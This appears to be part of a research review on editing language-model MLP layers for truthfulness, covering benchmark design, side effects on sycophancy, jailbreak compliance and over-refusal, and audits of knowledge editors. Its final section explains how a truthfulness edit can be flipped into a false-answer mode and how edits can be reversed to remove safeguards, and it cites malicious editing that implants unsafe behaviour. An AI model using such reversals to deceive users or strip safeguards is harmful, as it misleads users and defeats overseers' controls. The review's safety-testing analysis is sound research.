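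When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. An updated version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy. The highest score on it in December 2026 is 67, by Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong. No edited model from the studies appears to have a published score on this version, but the SimpleQA result suggests that the small ones would do far worse.

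Leading models still often guess. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, but that on 59% of the questions Astra doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model knows more, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

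In small models, missing facts limit what an MLP edit can achieve. In a leading model, an edit might help more by making the model decline to answer when it lacks the relevant facts, but nobody has shown that an MLP edit can do this in a model of that size.

Researchers could distinguish better recall from greater caution by running the same questions with and without an instruction to always answer. If an edit helps only when the model may decline, it has made the model more cautious without improving its recall. In August 2026, Epoch AI began instructing models not to decline questions on *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question recall test, and retired the scores it had measured without that instruction.

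### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test of an MLP edit would not need new methods, only a combination of existing ones:

1. **Written answers.** The model answers freely, with the same token limit before and after the edit. For recall questions, a second model compares each answer with a reference. For TruthfulQA, at least two judges from different companies rate truthfulness and informativeness separately, and people rate a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree.
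2. **Several datasets.** These should include the cleaned TruthfulQA, a recall test that penalises wrong guesses, and a set of questions whose true answers don't usually begin with "No". None should share questions or authors with the training data.
3. **A prompting baseline.** The unedited model answers with a short chain-of-thought prompt and with a prompt that asks only for brevity. The edited model then answers with the same prompts, because an edit could still be useful if its benefit adds to that of prompting.
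4. **A random-edit control.** The researchers make several random edits in the same layers and scale them to change the model's predictions on ordinary text by the same amount. For IMAE, a better control would be an identical unit trained on irrelevant answers with the length and style of HaluEval's false ones.
5. **Paired statistics.** The researchers publish the result for each question, the number of answers that changed in each direction, and an interval for the difference. They repeat the training with at least three random seeds.

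TruthfulQA alone is too small to reliably detect a true gain of three points. In Sun's test of self-critique, the original judge's verdict improved on 68 of the 817 questions and worsened on 43. If an edit changed verdicts at the same rate, detecting that gain with 80% probability would take about 1,200 questions. At the rate for TRACE-LD, which changed 160 verdicts, it would take about 1,700.

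## Effects on other abilities and behaviours

An edit that makes a model more truthful can also change how often it declines to answer, how easily users sway it and how well it does arithmetic. Researchers have measured such side effects for only some methods. The broadest test of behaviour involves H-neurons, the MLP neurons whose contribution predicts hallucinated answers.

### Scaling H-neurons

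Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of H-neurons by a factor α between 0 and 3 in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model complied in four situations:

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
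| FaithEval | A question and a passage containing invented facts | Giving the answer that the passage supports |
| Sycophancy | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after a correct answer | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Jailbreak | One of 390 forbidden questions in a template designed to get past safety training | Giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models (4 to 8 billion parameters) and 2.40 for the three larger ones (24 to 70 billion). Gao and colleagues don't give a unit for the slopes, but they plot compliance in percent, so the unit is probably percentage points per unit of α. If so, tripling the activations raised compliance by about six points in the smaller models and five in the larger ones, while silencing the neurons lowered it by two or three points.

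Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust to this kind of change. But H-neurons were more common in the smaller models, averaging 16 per 100,000 neurons compared with 7 in the larger ones. The experiment therefore changed a larger share of the smaller models' neurons, which could explain their steeper slope.

Compliance did not always rise with α. On FalseQA and Jailbreak, some models' compliance fluctuated or dipped at intermediate values. On the sycophancy test, Gemma-3-4B became more compliant at first and then less so. Gao and colleagues think strong amplification may push activations outside the model's normal range. If so, some of the changes at high α could come from general disruption. A control with random neurons would help to separate this disruption from effects specific to the chosen neurons, but they describe none for these tests.

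*Progress*, a personal project log from March 2026, reports such a control. Scaling 38 H-neurons in Gemma-3-4B had effects on FalseQA and FaithEval that scaling random neurons did not reproduce. In the jailbreak test, the log attributes the original slope to a 256-token limit on answers. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, scaling changed the style of compliance but not how often the model complied. This could happen if the unedited model opens with a long disclaimer and reaches the harmful part only after the cut-off, while the amplified model reaches it sooner. The log is informal and covers one small model, but anyone can check the explanation by rerunning the test with longer answers.

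### The over-compliance hypothesis

Gao and colleagues propose that H-neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. Inventing an answer would then be much the same as accepting a false premise or giving in to a user, because in each case the model provides what the user seems to want. If so, neurons found with trivia questions should also affect behaviour that has little to do with trivia, and the scaling experiment broadly supports this.

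An effect on the model's willingness to answer, rather than on its knowledge, could also explain why scaling the neurons barely changed accuracy in later tests. Silencing the neurons would reduce false answers only if the model could decline to answer instead. In five of the six domains that Vaddi and Vaddi tested, the model had to choose an option or a label, which left little room to decline.

Other evidence suggests that the four behaviours have partly separate causes. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a failure to refuse as a shift towards producing procedures, and sycophancy as a broad weakening of independent evaluation. This is evidence against a single mechanism, although a few shared neurons could still contribute to both behaviours.

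Whether a lower FaithEval score is a problem also depends on what one wants from a model. The model has to answer from a given passage, so a lower score means that it is less faithful to that passage. Fayyaz and colleagues, who steered mixture-of-experts models towards supplied documents, counted a higher score on FaithEval as an improvement. Silencing H-neurons might therefore make a system worse at using documents that are more reliable than its memory.

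Gao and colleagues caution that suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough, because reducing hallucination must be balanced against helpfulness. Their compliance tests don't measure how much helpfulness suffers. A model that declined every request would get a perfect score on FalseQA, FaithEval and Jailbreak, and one that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the sycophancy test. Their only check on ordinary ability was the TriviaQA score they used when selecting the neurons. Each test needs a counterpart in which compliance is right, such as questions with true premises and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

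*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy, or giving in to unsupported pressure, from changing an answer in response to real evidence. Methods that reduced one often reduced the other. The two behaviours relied on overlapping MLP neurons and attention heads, and their steering directions pointed partly the same way. The overlap varied between models and tasks. Removing the shared part of the directions modestly improved results on TruthfulQA, mostly through attention heads.

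Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Qwen3.5-2B, where silencing neurons stopped the model from giving in to users but also from correcting them. In the larger Qwen3-4B, giving in was spread over more neurons.

### Truthful answers that say little

Declining to answer is the easiest way for an edited model to become more truthful. This is sometimes the right response, and *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (2024) asks the model to reply "I have no comment" when it doesn't know. But a truth score rises whether the model declines questions it would have got wrong or right.

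Filtering out hallucinations can also remove more than half of a model's correct answers. *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (2025) describes a filter for models that answer questions about images. The filter uses a model's hidden states to decide when to withhold an answer, and does not edit MLP layers. It cut the share of hallucinated answers from 73.5% to 8.9%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 20.7% to 9.9%. With the filter, the system answered only about one question in five, and 53% of those answers were correct, compared with 22% before.

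On TruthfulQA, the product of truthfulness and informativeness can hide such a loss. GPT-3 with different prompts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with contrastive decoding show how far it can differ from the share of answers that are actually both:

| | True | Informative | Product | Actually both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, default prompt | 20.4 | 97.6 | 19.9 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58.1 | 63.3 | 36.8 | 21.4 |
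| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66 | 69 | 45.5 | 59 |
| with contrastive decoding | 93 | 61 | 56.7 | 57 |

The product overstates the improvement for both models. For GPT-3, it rose by 17 points, while the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 3. For Llama, it rose by 11 points, while that share fell by 2.

The product of the truthful and informative rates does limit the share of answers that are both. If the two rates are T and I, as fractions, and their product is p, this share is at most the smaller of T and I, which cannot exceed √p. It is at least T + I − 1, which cannot be less than 2√p − 1.

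TruthX, which edits both attention and MLP layers, raised the product of the true and informative rates from 31.9% to 65.5%. The share of answers that were both true and informative was therefore at most 56.5% before the edit and at least 61.9% after it, so it rose even in the worst case. ITI raised the product from 30.5% to 43.5% on LLaMA-7B. In that case, the share was at most 55.2% before and at least 31.9% after, so it may or may not have risen. Directly counting the answers that are both true and informative would remove this uncertainty without requiring extra data.

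### An early audit of edited models

The side effects of rewriting weights to change single facts are better documented. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made CounterFact edits one after another, then tested the edited models on general benchmarks. The table shows results for two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and ToxiGen tests whether a model can tell hateful statements from harmless ones.

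| | Edits | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 25.2 | 42.8 |
| ROME | 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 24.1 | 42.8 |
| ROME | 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 41.0 |
| ROME | 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 27.3 | 49.8 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 24.0 | 43.1 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3 | 9.9 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 62.3 | 40.0 | 28.2 | 42.5 |
| ROME | 20 | 61.5 | 40.0 | 27.4 | 42.5 |
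| ROME | 50 | 38.6 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 42.5 |
| ROME | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25.1 | 56.7 |
| MEMIT | 50 | 62.1 | 39.7 | 26.7 | 43.1 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 24.6 | 1.7 | 23.8 | 46.3 |

Both models kept most of their abilities after 20 edits with either method. ROME ruined them by 100 edits, and MEMIT by 500, when MMLU and GSM8K scores were zero. After 10,000 edits, the models that Li and colleagues tested replied to any input with an empty string or random characters.

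After 100 ROME edits, Llama-2-7B could answer almost no MMLU questions, yet its TruthfulQA score was higher than before. The MMLU test required the model to write an answer, whereas multiple-choice TruthfulQA only requires it to assign probabilities to supplied answers. A broken model can still do this, and random probabilities would score about 23%. A stable multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA is therefore no evidence that an edited model still works.

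Li and colleagues conclude that even a few dozen edits compromise safety, but the ToxiGen scores are weak support for this. Several badly damaged models scored exactly 43.3% or 56.7%, which add up to 100%, as would happen if the models each gave every statement the same label. The unedited Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B already scored slightly below 43.3%, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of safety in them.

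The results for the chat models are somewhat better evidence. Twenty ROME edits lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's ToxiGen score from 51.8% to 48.7%, and 50 edits lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's TruthfulQA score from 39.2% to 26.4%. However, Mistral's MMLU score also fell, from 53.5% to 41.2%, so its lower TruthfulQA score may just reflect general damage to the model.

Li and colleagues also report that larger models withstand editing better. They compared six Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but most scored close to chance on MMLU before any edit. Ten ROME edits reduced the largest Pythia model's score from 26.2% to 2.6% but barely affected the smaller Llama-2-7B. Model family therefore seems to matter more than size.

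Two other editors, PMET and MEND, left Llama-2-7B's MMLU score at about 45.7% after 1,000 edits. However, the audit did not measure whether the edits worked, and an editor that changes nothing would also do no damage. PMET reduced Mistral-7B's scores to zero after only 20 edits. Some of the published numbers are probably mistakes, since PMET's safety scores on Llama-2-7B are almost identical to ROME's up to 100 edits, even though only ROME had destroyed the model's other abilities by then.

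### Audits of newer editors

Tests of general ability have since become routine. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) notes that evaluations have repeatedly found this damage, and checks for it with MMLU and five tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Newer editors last longer than ROME, but many still fail eventually.

In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), four editing methods, including AlphaEdit, caused sharp drops in MMLU and sentiment scores during 10,000 CounterFact edits, often to near-random levels, while the paper's own method, GEdit, caused no sharp drop. Each test used 200 questions, so the standard error was up to about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a small loss.

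Editing longer passages of text can do damage much sooner. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested such edits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After 100 edits, two other methods had near-zero accuracy on three language tasks, and a third had collapsed by 500. Guessing would get about half right on these two-answer tasks, so scores near zero suggest that the models no longer gave valid answers. Scores with ManiEdit's own method stayed close to the unedited model's.

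Both comparisons come from researchers presenting a new editing method, who have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with. For AlphaEdit, though, Suresh and Hariharan's independent reproduction supports the same conclusion.

Editing does not always damage a model's other abilities. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapted MEMIT to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. After editing, the average score over six tasks stayed within 0.5 points of the original for the model LLaDA and within 1.8 points for Dream.

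Ability tests can also miss changes in behaviour. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that editing Llama-2-7B changed how many harmful answers it gave in pseudocode, while its MMLU score stayed within half a point of the original 45.2%. The paper concludes that the edits did not hinder general abilities. But the edited model that gave the fewest harmful answers scored 27.3% on TruthfulQA's MC1, down from 29.9%. This loss, about 21 questions, is nearly as large as IMAE's gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

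*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) deliberately inserted false facts, biases and unsafe behaviour into two Llama chat models, five edits at a time. The models' scores for general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Good scores on such tests therefore show that an edit has preserved a model's general abilities, but not that the edit is safe.

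### Which side effects each method measured

The main methods differ widely in what their developers and later researchers checked:

| | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| IMAE | Memory use and speed | General abilities, refusals, written answers, agreement with users |
| H-neuron scaling | Four kinds of compliance; TriviaQA when selecting neurons | Helpfulness on legitimate requests, mathematics, programming |
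| Steer2Edit | Mathematics, programming, common sense, over-refusal | Agreement with users |
| AlphaEdit | General abilities, refusals, answers about similar subjects | Agreement with users |
| THESIS-MoE | MMLU, TruthfulQA, mathematics | Longer replies |

Kadotani and colleagues did not test IMAE for behavioural side effects. Such tests matter because an edit can do damage that the benchmark used to evaluate it does not detect. For example, one of Hassani and colleagues' edits to reduce sycophancy lowered Granite's TruthfulQA score by a third.

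### A truthful mode that can be reversed

IMAE has a further hazard. It makes the model more truthful by subtracting the output of a unit trained to produce falsehoods, and changing one number, σ, from −1 to +1 adds that output instead. Anyone who has the weights can therefore switch between the two modes without any training.

The false mode may even work better than the truthful one, because it is trained on examples of the false answers it should produce, while the truthful mode is trained without any true answers. Kadotani and colleagues have not published scores for the false mode.

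Removing the switch from the software would not stop people from recovering the false mode. A developer could fix σ at −1 by reversing the sign of every weight in the unit's down-projection and always adding the result. Someone else could then reverse the signs again. Keeping the weights on a private server would prevent this, but then nobody could download the model.

Other edits can also be reversed. Anyone with both the original model and one edited by Steer2Edit can subtract one set of weights from the other to recover the change, then apply it in the opposite direction. Applying TruthX's edit in the opposite direction more than halved Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 score. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that people could use weight editing to remove safeguards or amplify biases, and could redistribute edited models without a clear record of their origin. They recommend testing edits for safety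 as well as ability, documenting their intended use, and possibly restricting access to edits that affect safety.

For an open-weight model, IMAE probably adds little to what a determined attacker can already do, since anyone could train a separate anti-expert on false answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. Accidents may be the greater concern. A wrong sign in a configuration file would turn the truthful model into one trained to give plausible false answers, and a test of fluency might not catch the mistake. Before deployment, an operator could check for this by asking a few questions that the two modes are known to answer differently.
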